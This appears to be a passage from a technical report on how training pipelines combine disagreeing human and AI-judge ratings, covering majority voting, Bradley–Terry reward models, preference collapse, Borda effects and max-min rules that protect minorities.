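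Another clue is whether the same people disagree about the same things. If each annotator objected to jokes at random 20 percent of the time, the chance that a given annotator would object to every one of ten jokes about a religion would be roughly one in ten million. If twenty people do, they almost certainly have something in common, though it might be a misreading of the task. A project can find such groups without demographic data by sorting annotators by how often they agree with each other, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does.

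Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for this kind of pattern in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Of the test posts on which annotators disagreed, 42.6 percent were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The annotators had also highlighted the words behind their choices. In 58 percent of the pairs who chose different labels for these posts, both annotators had highlighted more than half of the words that either had highlighted, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words.

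Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that people read the same content but set different thresholds for hate. The highlights make it less likely that annotators misread the posts, though even a careless reader might mark an obvious slur. The clustering of disputes around "offensive" is weaker evidence, because that label lies between the other two in severity and small random errors would also produce many disputes there. The researchers acknowledge that with three annotators per post and no demographic data, they cannot separate cultural differences from personal ones, or either from noise.

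Zhang and colleagues identified ten causes of disagreement over which of two chatbot answers is better, in the following proportions. The columns add up to more than 100 percent because people could disagree about a pair for several reasons.

| Source of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
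| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

The row closest to Case A is "errors in the answers". Zhang and colleagues note that such errors can be hard to spot and that people judge their seriousness differently. In these cases the dissenter may be the only person who noticed the mistake, and a rule that removes outliers would discard her judgment. The proportions depend heavily on the prompts, as the zeros in the second column show. Even the researchers agreed only moderately when classifying the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

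They also tested whether a model could find disputed pairs without the need to buy several judgments of each. Ordinary reward models did not reliably give the two answers in a disputed pair similar scores. Using small score differences to identify disputed pairs worked slightly less well than guessing, with results between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models trained to predict the spread of opinion as well as its average reached between 0.58 and 0.65. That might help a developer decide where to ask more people, but it is too inaccurate for deciding which judgments are mistakes.

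*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes an attempt to predict the views of a particular minority. One model identified the group that an online comment might harm. A second predicted how offensive individual annotators would find the comment on a scale from 0 to 4, using their demographic details and answers to questions about their online experience. A moderator could review the comment when the targeted group's predicted view differed from the majority's. The system's average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that used only the text.

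The gain is useful, but the method can still make many errors. When the researchers checked 100 comments by hand, the first model had named exactly the right set of targeted groups in 58. More than nine in ten annotator profiles each matched only one person, so the second model may have partly learned to recognise individuals. The method would also struggle with Case B, because its data recorded how important religion was to each annotator but not which religion they followed. Fleisig and colleagues say that such predictions should help developers find cases for a community to judge, and should not replace recruiting its members.

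A stated reason gives the developer something to check. The label "unsafe" alone could be a slip, but if the rater adds "this dose endangers people with kidney disease", a pharmacist can confirm or reject the claim. Reasons can also change how training uses a judgment. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) asked users of a car-racing simulator to choose between short clips and say whether safety was the reason. An ordinary preference could count as 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 means indifference, while a preference for safety counted as 1. Using the stated reasons could make the resulting driving safer, sometimes with worse performance. The experiment did not test language models or disputes between people.

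Expertise matters most when it matches the question. A nurse's overall accuracy on medical questions may not predict how well she judges kidney doses, and standard Dawid–Skene does not distinguish topics. Estimating her error rates on kidney questions alone would not help if the method still measured her against the answers of 97 people who know less. The developer needs some outside standard, such as gold answers from kidney specialists or a dosing reference.

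### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed asking each person to answer a question and predict how many others will give each answer. Their method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect most others to say yes too. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect many others to say yes. As a result, "no" receives more votes than the group predicted.

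Suppose the 100 annotators in Case A predict, on average, that 1 percent will answer "unsafe" and 99 percent will answer "safe". The actual figures are 3 percent and 97 percent. Because "unsafe" got more votes than predicted, it is the surprisingly popular answer and wins.

A simple model shows why this can work. Suppose 0.5 percent of annotators would mistakenly call a safe dose unsafe, while 3 percent would call a dangerous dose unsafe. Annotators know these figures but not which kind of dose they are looking at. If their average estimate is a 20 percent chance that the dose is dangerous, they will predict on average that 1 percent of annotators will call it unsafe (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3). As long as they are uncertain, their average prediction falls between 0.5 and 3 percent, so a dangerous dose will draw more objections than they predicted and a safe dose fewer.

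The method therefore depends on some people knowing the truth, and on people predicting fairly well how others would answer in each situation and honestly reporting both their answer and their prediction. If annotators underestimate how careless their colleagues are, ordinary slips will look like knowledge that most people lack. Chance can also mislead when few people object. If 1 percent of people object on average, three or more out of 100 will object about 8 percent of the time. Over thousands of answers, this would produce hundreds of false alarms, so the result is better used as a reason to consult an expert than as a final label.

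The method does not settle questions of value. Suppose annotators in Case B predict that 10 percent will find the joke degrading, and 20 percent do. The method then selects "degrading". If the religious community's objections are well known and everyone predicts 25 percent, the method selects "harmless", even though the same 20 percent object for the same reasons. The comparison measures how well other people know the community's views, which has no bearing on how much weight those views deserve. In the Philadelphia question, a correct answer explains why the informed minority is larger than predicted. When people disagree because they value different things, there may be no correct answer to find.

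### Dropping disputed answers

Some developers do the opposite and remove disagreement from training. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI judges in a form of reinforcement learning where a judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria. The paper uses two judges and a rule called drop-on-disagreement.

The language model writes eight answers to each prompt, and both judges rate each answer from 1 to 5. The rule divides the gap between the two ratings by 4, the largest possible gap. If the result is above a threshold (0.30 in the medical experiments), the training program replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers to that prompt. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, so an answer given the average reward has no effect.

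A model trained on the average of two judges' ratings scored 0.307 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Dropping the roughly 5 percent of answers the judges disagreed on most raised the score to 0.347, slightly above the 0.338 achieved using the better judge alone. The best version, which used another pair of judges and weighted their ratings by confidence, scored 0.364, compared with 0.330 without dropping any answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, dropping about 24 percent of answers did not produce a statistically significant improvement over the best single judge.

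The effect of the threshold was erratic. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the model scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2 percent dropped, 0.330 with 5 percent and 0.251 with 14 percent. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2 percent should lower the score so much when dropping 5 percent raises it, and chance differences between training runs may partly explain the pattern. The confidence intervals for HealthBench come from resampling test results, so they do not cover such differences.

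Suppose the two judges assess the dose in Case A. One notices the danger and scores the answer 1, while the other scores it 5. Under plain averaging, the answer gets 3, so if the other seven answers average 4, training makes the dangerous one less likely. Under drop-on-disagreement, it gets 4, so training makes it neither more nor less likely. Liu and colleagues warn that the rule could exclude cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses. A developer could keep the gain in reliability and still send these answers to a human expert, since the program has already found them.

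Agreement between AI judges is also a poor sign that people agree. When Zhang and colleagues tested an AI judge on MultiPref, it picked a winner in 74 percent of the pairs that people had disagreed on and 73 percent of the pairs they had agreed on. Two such judges could confidently choose the same answer where human annotators were divided, and the rule would then drop nothing.

### Feedback given in bad faith

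A coordinated group can produce every sign of a genuine minority described above. People who have agreed in advance to give false answers will repeat them when asked again, object to the same items and offer similar reasons. They can also defeat the surprisingly popular method, because an answer that a few people have secretly agreed to give will be more common than everyone else predicted. Honest annotators may also exaggerate to sway the result, but that depends on the rule for combining votes.

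Dawid–Skene can detect a few people who always give the wrong answer, and can learn from them by reversing their answers. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that if there are too many such people, the model cannot separate the truth from the lies, although they found no sign of adversarial labelling in their own data. A group that lies on only one subject would look much like the nurses, who also differ from the majority on only one subject.

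A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the votes. Choosing annotators at random from a known population makes it harder for a coordinated group to get in than open recruitment does, and checking claimed qualifications makes it harder for people to pose as nurses. In Case A, the developer can also check whether the dose endangers kidney patients. If it does, the answer needs correcting, whatever the motives of those who reported it. The claim in Case B is about how a joke sounds to members of a community, so the developer cannot check it directly. The developer has to find out whether the objectors belong to that community and whether other members, recruited separately, hear the joke the same way.

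## What standard training does to a split judgment

Suppose the developer in Case B checks the 20 objections, concludes that they are genuine and keeps them in the data. The objections can still disappear during training, because training combines conflicting judgments into a single model. How much of the minority view remains depends on how the developer turns votes into labels, fits the reward model to those labels and optimizes the policy.

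Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so suppose each annotator compares the joke with a neutral reply without a joke. The 80 people who find the joke harmless prefer it, and the 20 objectors prefer the neutral reply.

### Majority vote

Many developers replace the votes on each comparison with one label, the majority's choice. If three randomly chosen annotators judge each comparison, the neutral reply wins only when at least two of them are objectors. The probability of that is

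3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or 10.4 percent. Collecting more votes lowers it further, to 5.8 percent with five annotators and 2.0 percent with nine. A panel of nine has an 87 percent chance of including at least one objector, but the objectors almost never change the label.

If a dataset contains 1,000 similar comparisons with three votes each, about 104 labels will favour the neutral reply, so the reward model's training data will represent the minority view at about half its real share. If all 100 annotators judge every comparison, every label will favour the joke, and the minority view will be missing from the training data.

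### Fitting the reward model

A developer can also skip the vote and train on all 100 judgments. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer y beats answer z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. For each comparison, training adds this loss:

log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(other))))

The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other one, and it is large when the scores are the wrong way round. Let d be the joke's score minus the neutral reply's. The average loss over the 100 annotators is

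0.8 × log(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.2 × log(1 + e^d)

Raising d reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where σ(d) = 0.8, which gives d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. With this gap, the reward model predicts that the joke will win 80 percent of comparisons, which matches the actual split.

The objectors' votes keep the gap small. Without them, the loss would keep falling as d grew, and only an early stop or a penalty on large scores would limit d. Majority voting weakens this effect. With three votes per comparison, the majority prefers the joke 89.6 percent of the time, and the gap grows to ln(0.896/0.104), or 2.15.

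Even an accurate gap does not show that the objections came from one community, or how strongly its members felt. The gap would also be 1.39 if all 100 annotators had no firm opinion and each picked the joke 80 percent of the time.

### Optimizing the policy

The last step trains the policy to produce answers with high scores while staying close to the original model. Halpern and colleagues write the goal as maximizing

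average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy, original policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β sets how strongly training pursues reward. (Some papers use the same letter for the strength of the penalty, which reverses its meaning.) If training reaches the best possible policy, the probability of each answer is

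π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y))

where π_base is the original model. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give the joke or the neutral reply. The odds of the joke after training are then exp(β × d), which is 4^β for the 80 to 20 split.

| β | Odds of the more popular answer, 55–45 split | 80–20 split | 80–20 split after three-person majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
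| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 8.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 74 to 1 |
| 5 | 2.7 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | about 47,000 to 1 |

With β = 1, the policy gives the joke 80 percent of the time and the neutral reply 20 percent, matching the annotators' split. With β = 5, it gives the neutral reply about once in 1,025 answers. Both policies use the same reward model, which predicts the annotators' split exactly. The minority's answer nearly disappears at β = 5 because the policy multiplies the score gap by β and then takes the exponential.

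As optimization gets stronger, the policy concentrates on a few high-scoring answers, even when the scores reflect support for a wider range. Researchers call this preference collapse. At an optimization strength of β = 20, a 55 to 45 division of opinion becomes odds of 55 to 1. Testing the reward model alone will not reveal the collapse, because its scores can still reflect the original split.

The original model also affects the result. If it gave the neutral reply nine times as often as the joke, training with β = 1 would raise the joke to only 31 percent. With β = 5, the trained model would still give the joke 114 times as often as the neutral reply. An answer that the original model never produces keeps a probability of zero under this formula, however high its score.

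Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy without a separate reward model, uses the same kind of loss. It replaces each answer's score with the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed that answer's probability. The 80 to 20 split therefore pulls the policy toward the joke in the same way.

Preventing collapse would not necessarily satisfy the objectors. A policy that matches the 80 to 20 split tells the joke to four out of five people who ask, including members of the religious community. Matching the split would be dangerous in Case A. If 97 annotators preferred the answer with the harmful dose to a safe one, the policy would recommend the harmful dose 97 percent of the time. For questions with a correct answer, a developer may want training to amplify the majority's preference, provided the majority is right. Matching the split makes more sense where several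 answers are acceptable and people would benefit from seeing different ones.

### Why the majority's favourite can lose

When there are only two answers, this kind of training gives the more popular one the higher score, but it may not when there are three or more. The common description of it as favouring the majority, which Ali and colleagues also apply to using a single reward model, may therefore not always hold.

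Suppose 51 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 49 percent rank them B, C, A. A is the majority's first choice and beats both B and C by 51 to 49. Everyone prefers B to C.

If annotators compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry training gives B the highest score, about 0.71, compared with 0 for A and about −0.80 for C. The reward model predicts that B would beat A 67 percent of the time, although B wins only 49 percent of their comparisons. With β = 5 and equal starting odds, the policy produces B about 35 times as often as A.

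B wins because Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. A beats each rival 51 percent of the time, so its score is 0.51. B's score is (0.49 + 1.00)/2 = 0.745, and C's is 0.245.

The proof that Halpern and colleagues give assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer:

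1. Let P(y beats z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. Draw both answers at random from the candidates. Training minimizes the average of −P(y beats z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)).
2. At the minimum, a tiny change in r(y) no longer changes the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives: average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z). The model's predicted win rate for each answer therefore equals its actual win rate.
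3. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises whenever r(y) rises, because σ is an increasing function.
4. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the two rankings are the same.

In the example, the model has to match A's average win rate of 51 percent and B's of 74.5 percent. It can do so only by getting individual comparisons wrong, including the one between A and B.

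The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century. The equation in step 2 appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training can apply the Borda rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

The result also depends on which answers annotators compare. B wins because the comparisons include C, an answer that nobody ranks first. If C made up less than 2 percent of the candidates and A and B made up the rest, A would win. A developer can therefore change the outcome by changing how often a weak answer appears, even if every annotator's preferences stay the same.

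Borda scoring favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others dislike. This can help a minority that objects to an answer, because their low rankings pull down its average score, but it does little for a minority that wants something unusual. If 20 percent of people want a religious reply to a message about grief and everyone else ranks that reply last, its Borda score is 0.2. Halpern and colleagues cite the standard criticism that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

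In Case B, the objectors need a compromise that the other annotators also like. Suppose the options include a second joke unrelated to religion. The 80 prefer the original joke, then the second joke, then the neutral reply. The 20 prefer the second joke, then the neutral reply, then the original. The original still wins, with a Borda score of 0.80 to the second joke's 0.60. With these rankings and equal sampling, the second joke would win only if fewer than two thirds of annotators preferred the original.

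### What majority labels change

Halpern and colleagues explain that if the developer first replaces the votes with majority labels, training instead ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule. Under this rule, a win by 51 to 49 counts the same as a win by 100 to 0.

In the example with A, B and C, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none. Copeland therefore ranks A first, although 49 percent of annotators rank it last, while Borda ranks B first, which nobody ranks last. The same opinions can produce different winners, depending on a step that many developers treat as routine data cleaning.

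The Copeland result assumes that each label shows what most of the population prefers, but a vote among three people often doesn't. When 51 percent of the population prefers A to B, a three-person panel chooses A only 51.5 percent of the time. Over many panels, the labels record a nearly even split, so B still wins. In this example, each pair would need roughly 460 annotators for majority labels to make A the winner. With small panels, majority voting exaggerates the differences that go into the Borda calculation, and it approaches the Copeland rule only as the panels grow.

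### Near-duplicate answers

Borda scores depend on which candidates are compared, and language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. For example, the model in Case B might write four neutral replies that differ only in wording. Suppose annotators rank all four where they ranked the original neutral reply and have no preference among them.

| Candidates | Borda score, original joke | Borda score, second joke | Original joke's lead in reward |
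|---|---|---|---|
| Two jokes and one neutral reply | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Two jokes and four similar neutral replies | 0.80 | 0.84 | −0.23 |

The three extra copies of the neutral reply make the second joke the winner, because it wins every comparison with them, while the original joke wins only 80 percent. With β = 5 and equal starting odds for the two jokes, the policy was 34 times as likely to produce the original joke as the second. With the copies added, it is about 3 times as likely to produce the second. Here the change helps the objectors, but extra copies of another answer could just as easily hurt them.

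*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies this problem mathematically. According to Halpern and colleagues, the paper sets two requirements for adding a near-copy of an existing answer. The two versions should receive almost the same score, and the scores of the existing answers should barely change. The paper proves that standard Bradley–Terry training does not meet them.

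They also proposed a correction that places answers in a mathematical space where similar answers are close together. Each answer's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights, and a small penalty keeps the scores from growing too large. In Case B, the four neutral replies would split roughly the weight that one had before, and the original joke would regain its lead.

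This correction makes the result less arbitrary, but it does not protect minorities. It also relies on a similarity measure that someone has to choose. The proof assumes that people's preferences change gradually as answers become less similar by that measure. But one word can turn a harmless joke into an insult, and one digit can turn a safe dose into a dangerous one. If the measure treats the two versions as near-duplicates, the correction may push their scores together, even though the difference between them is what the objectors noticed.

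### When training reverses a unanimous preference

A reward model that can score every answer separately always preserves unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer does at least as well against every other candidate, so its Borda score is higher. Real reward models cannot score every answer separately because they apply the same learned parameters to all of them. This lets them score text that no annotator has seen, but a change made to fit one comparison also affects the others.

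Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this can make training reverse a preference that every annotator shares. Their proof covers reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, with learned weights, and it applies to a broad family of loss functions that includes the Bradley–Terry loss.

A small invented example shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose a reward model judges jokes only by their boldness and clarity. For any two jokes that differ in boldness, 80 percent of annotators prefer the bolder one and 20 percent prefer the milder one. When two jokes are equally bold, everyone prefers the clearer one. Annotators compare all six pairs of these four jokes equally often:

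| Joke | Boldness | Clarity | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Z | 4 | 1 | 1.72 |

The loss is lowest with a weight of about 0.68 on boldness and −1.00 on clarity. X therefore scores below W, although every annotator prefers X to W.

Joke Z causes the problem. It beats each of the other three jokes with 80 percent support, and Y beats W with the same support. But Z is four times as bold as Y, so a score based on boldness alone would greatly overstate Z's support. Z is also the clearest joke, so a negative weight on clarity lowers its score. This improves the fit on Z's three comparisons and barely worsens it on the comparison between W and X, which differ only slightly in clarity.

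The model could have ranked W and X correctly with small positive weights on clarity, which would also match how both groups of annotators judge jokes. The negative weight gives a lower Bradley–Terry loss because the loss measures total fit across all comparisons and doesn't treat a unanimous one differently.

The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how often they occur. The proof assumes fixed features, whereas developers usually train a reward model's features along with its weights, which gives the model more freedom. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. If training can lose a preference that everyone shares, it doesn't guarantee that a minority's judgments will move the scores in the direction the minority intended.

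### An experiment with five ways of handling disagreement

The calculations above assume ideal training. To see what happens in practice, Ali and colleagues trained real models on the same set of ratings, handled in different ways. Each of their 1,095 participants read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filters, which was sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

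The study covered 1,761 pairs of prompts and answers, with an average of 3.1 raters each. Raters gave different scores on the five-point scale in 85 percent of cases. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train seven open models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on five versions of the toxicity ratings. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. These were the average changes compared with the untrained models:

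| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| The average rating, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

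The results support the first conclusion better than the second. The five training sets differed in size, and the researchers do not report adjusting for this. Since raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the 1,761 answers, the set with full agreement would contain only about 260. It may have done poorly as much because it had too little data as because it lacked dissent.

The fairest comparison is between the average, the most common rating and one rater's rating, because each provides one label per answer. Training on the average reduced toxicity 45 percent more than training on the most common rating. Averaging removes dissent, since ratings of 1, 1 and 4 become a 2, but it did almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that the main benefit came from using everyone's ratings to estimate how toxic an answer was. Using the most common rating did only slightly better than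 using a single rater. With five possible ratings, three raters often all give different ones, and breaking the tie at random amounts to choosing one rater.

The outcome measure was also a set of toxicity scores from GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't show whether the outvoted raters were more satisfied with the answers. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the automated scores 85 percent of the time on average. The researchers used only prompts about gender, so the results may not apply to medical advice or religious jokes.

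Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's by 0.035. The difference between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote was more than twice as large, at 0.084, although differences in dataset size may account for some of it. A developer who recruits a balanced group of raters could therefore lose more through the way it combines their ratings than it gained from recruiting them.

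### Majority labels and misplaced confidence

Majority voting can also make a model overconfident. When two annotators call a post hate speech and one calls it offensive, the majority label is hate speech and omits the disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues tested this effect using HateXplain, the dataset of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal.

They trained three versions of BERT, a small language model often used to classify text. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each category. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged their predicted judgments. The researchers tested all three on 1,892 posts:

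| Version | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

The last column covers only posts on which annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive". When the majority-label model was wrong about one of these posts, it gave its answer an average probability of 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for the model with separate annotators. All three models had an overall accuracy of about 69 percent, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss both the difference in confidence and the drop in accuracy of more than 20 percentage points on disputed posts.

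Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the problem starts with the labels, since none of the three methods improved accuracy on disputed posts, but this test doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If accuracy means matching the majority label, it doesn't measure whether a model correctly reports a divided opinion. The majority label is also unreliable. If two thirds of all possible annotators would call a post hateful and one third would call it offensive, a new panel of three would choose "hateful" only 74 percent of the time, so no model could predict every such label correctly.

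The difference in confidence is more informative, but lower confidence on mistakes doesn't prove that a model's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, because a model that was less confident about everything would produce the same result. Averaging 106 different predictions also tends to lower the highest probability, whether or not the post is controversial.

With only three annotators per post, an outvoted label may also be a misreading. Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesize that reward models are overconfident in the same way. The Bradley–Terry calculation gives some reason to expect this. In Case B, a reward model trained on three-person majority votes would predict that the joke wins 90 percent of the time, when only 80 percent of people prefer it.

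## Aggregation rules that protect minorities

Standard training favours answers with high average support, so the 20 objectors in Case B lose when the other 80 annotators outweigh them. A developer who wants a different result can change the rule for combining judgments. Some rules help whichever group is worst off, some give each view a share of the answers, and some reward only answers that opposed groups both accept. Each has a drawback, and one of the best-known alternatives protects majorities rather than minorities.

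### Training for the worst-off group

The max-min rule chooses the option under which the worst-off group does best. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned it into a training method:

1. Decide how many groups to look for, and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to the choices that annotator made.
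3. Refit each group's reward model on its members' comparisons. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.
4. Calculate the average reward that each group receives from the current policy, and find the group with the lowest.
5. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Return to step 4.

Suppose an 80 percent majority and a 20 percent minority value two answers as follows:

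| | Majority | Minority | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Averaging selects answer 1, while max-min selects answer 2. Under max-min, the majority loses 0.4 and the minority gains 0.6, which many people would consider fair.

Now suppose answer 2 is worth only 0.1 to each group. Max-min still chooses it, because 0.1 is more than 0. The majority loses 0.9 so that the minority can gain 0.1. The result would be the same if the minority were 1 percent of the population, because the rule does not depend on group size. A very small group can therefore veto an answer that nearly everyone else values highly.

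The rule also requires scores that mean the same thing for both groups, and Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee this because it determines only the differences between scores. Adding 0.7 to both of the minority's scores in the table would leave every predicted comparison unchanged. But the lowest score for answer 1 would become 0.7 and the lowest for answer 2 would stay at 0.6, so max-min would choose answer 1 instead. Researchers can rule out such shifts by restricting the form of the reward model, but then that restriction partly determines who counts as worst off.

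Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method by having GPT-2 write film reviews. They simulated an 80 percent majority that wanted positive reviews and a 20 percent minority that wanted short ones. With a single reward model, the trained policy wrote positive reviews and ignored the preference for brevity. With max-min, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was fairly easy to settle, since one review can satisfy both groups.

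A larger test used a model with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 play the annotators, in three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model beat the original. Averaged over the three pairs, the win rates were:

| Training method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, ten from A for each one from B | 55.0% | 45.4% |

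For group B, max-min scored about 4 points higher than a single reward model trained on equal groups. It beat the most unbalanced model by nearly 12 points, but that overstates the rule's effect because the paper describes fitting max-min's group reward models to equal numbers of annotators from each group. The test had only 50 prompts, so chance may account for some of the 4-point gain.

### When the worst-off group is small

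In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. They found that under max-min, the two groups fared similarly well only once the minority reached about 20 percent.

Step 3 is the weak point because it fits the minority's reward model only to the minority's data. The bound on that model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group that supplied 100 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons has a bound about ten times as wide as the full dataset would give. Training then optimizes the policy heavily for a poor estimate of what the minority wants.

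The SharedRep-RLHF method keeps the max-min rule but changes the reward models. It learns a set of shared features from everyone's comparisons, then learns how much weight each group gives to each feature. In Case B, the objectors and the other annotators may both like clear, short jokes and differ mainly over jokes about religion. All 100 annotators can help the model learn to recognise clarity, so the model has less to learn from the 20 objectors' comparisons alone.

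Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on film reviews and on school mathematics. In the mathematics task, the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted explanations that proceed by guiding questions, while both gave some weight to correct answers. The table shows how well each trained model satisfied the minority:

| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, SharedRep |
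|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A max-min policy trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics. Shared features closed part of the gap, with the largest gains for small minorities. On mathematics, plain max-min did better once the minority reached 15 percent. It also scored much lower at 5 percent than at 1 percent, so something other than the amount of minority data must have affected the results.

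The experiments used small models and simulated groups whose preferences overlapped by design. Where groups have nothing in common, the method reduces to ordinary max-min, which limits its value in Case A. If only the nurses care how a drug affects failing kidneys, the model learns little about that feature from the other annotators' comparisons. The nurses may not form a group in step 2, since they agree with everyone else on most questions. If they did, max-min would treat their objection the same way whether or not the dose was dangerous.

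### Rules between the average and the worst case

A developer can protect the worst-off group without giving it a complete veto. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe methods for training with weighted p-means, a family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum. For two groups that receive a and b from an answer, the p-mean is

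(0.8 × a^p + 0.2 × b^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the average, and as p falls it gives more weight to the group that receives less. In the original example, the rule switches from answer 1 to answer 2 when p drops below about 0.44. If answer 2 is worth only 0.1 to each group, p has to drop below 0.10, and if the minority is also just 1 percent of the population, p has to drop below 0.004. So group size matters again, as long as p is above zero. At zero or below, the minority gets nothing from answer 1, so the rule values that answer at zero and the minority's veto returns.

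Someone still has to choose p, and changing it normally means retraining the model. Shapira and colleagues reduce this work by splitting the problem into a series of weighted averages. They also developed a way to build a small portfolio of policies that does nearly as well as possible across a wide range of rules, so that a developer can compare the results before choosing one.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct compromise, which is to maximize average welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a set floor. In the earlier case where answer 2 is worth 0.1 to each group, a floor of 0.05 lets the policy give answer 1 half the time. The majority then receives 0.55 on average, instead of 0.1 under max-min, and the minority receives 0.05. Setting the floor at the highest level everyone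 can reach makes the rule the same as max-min.

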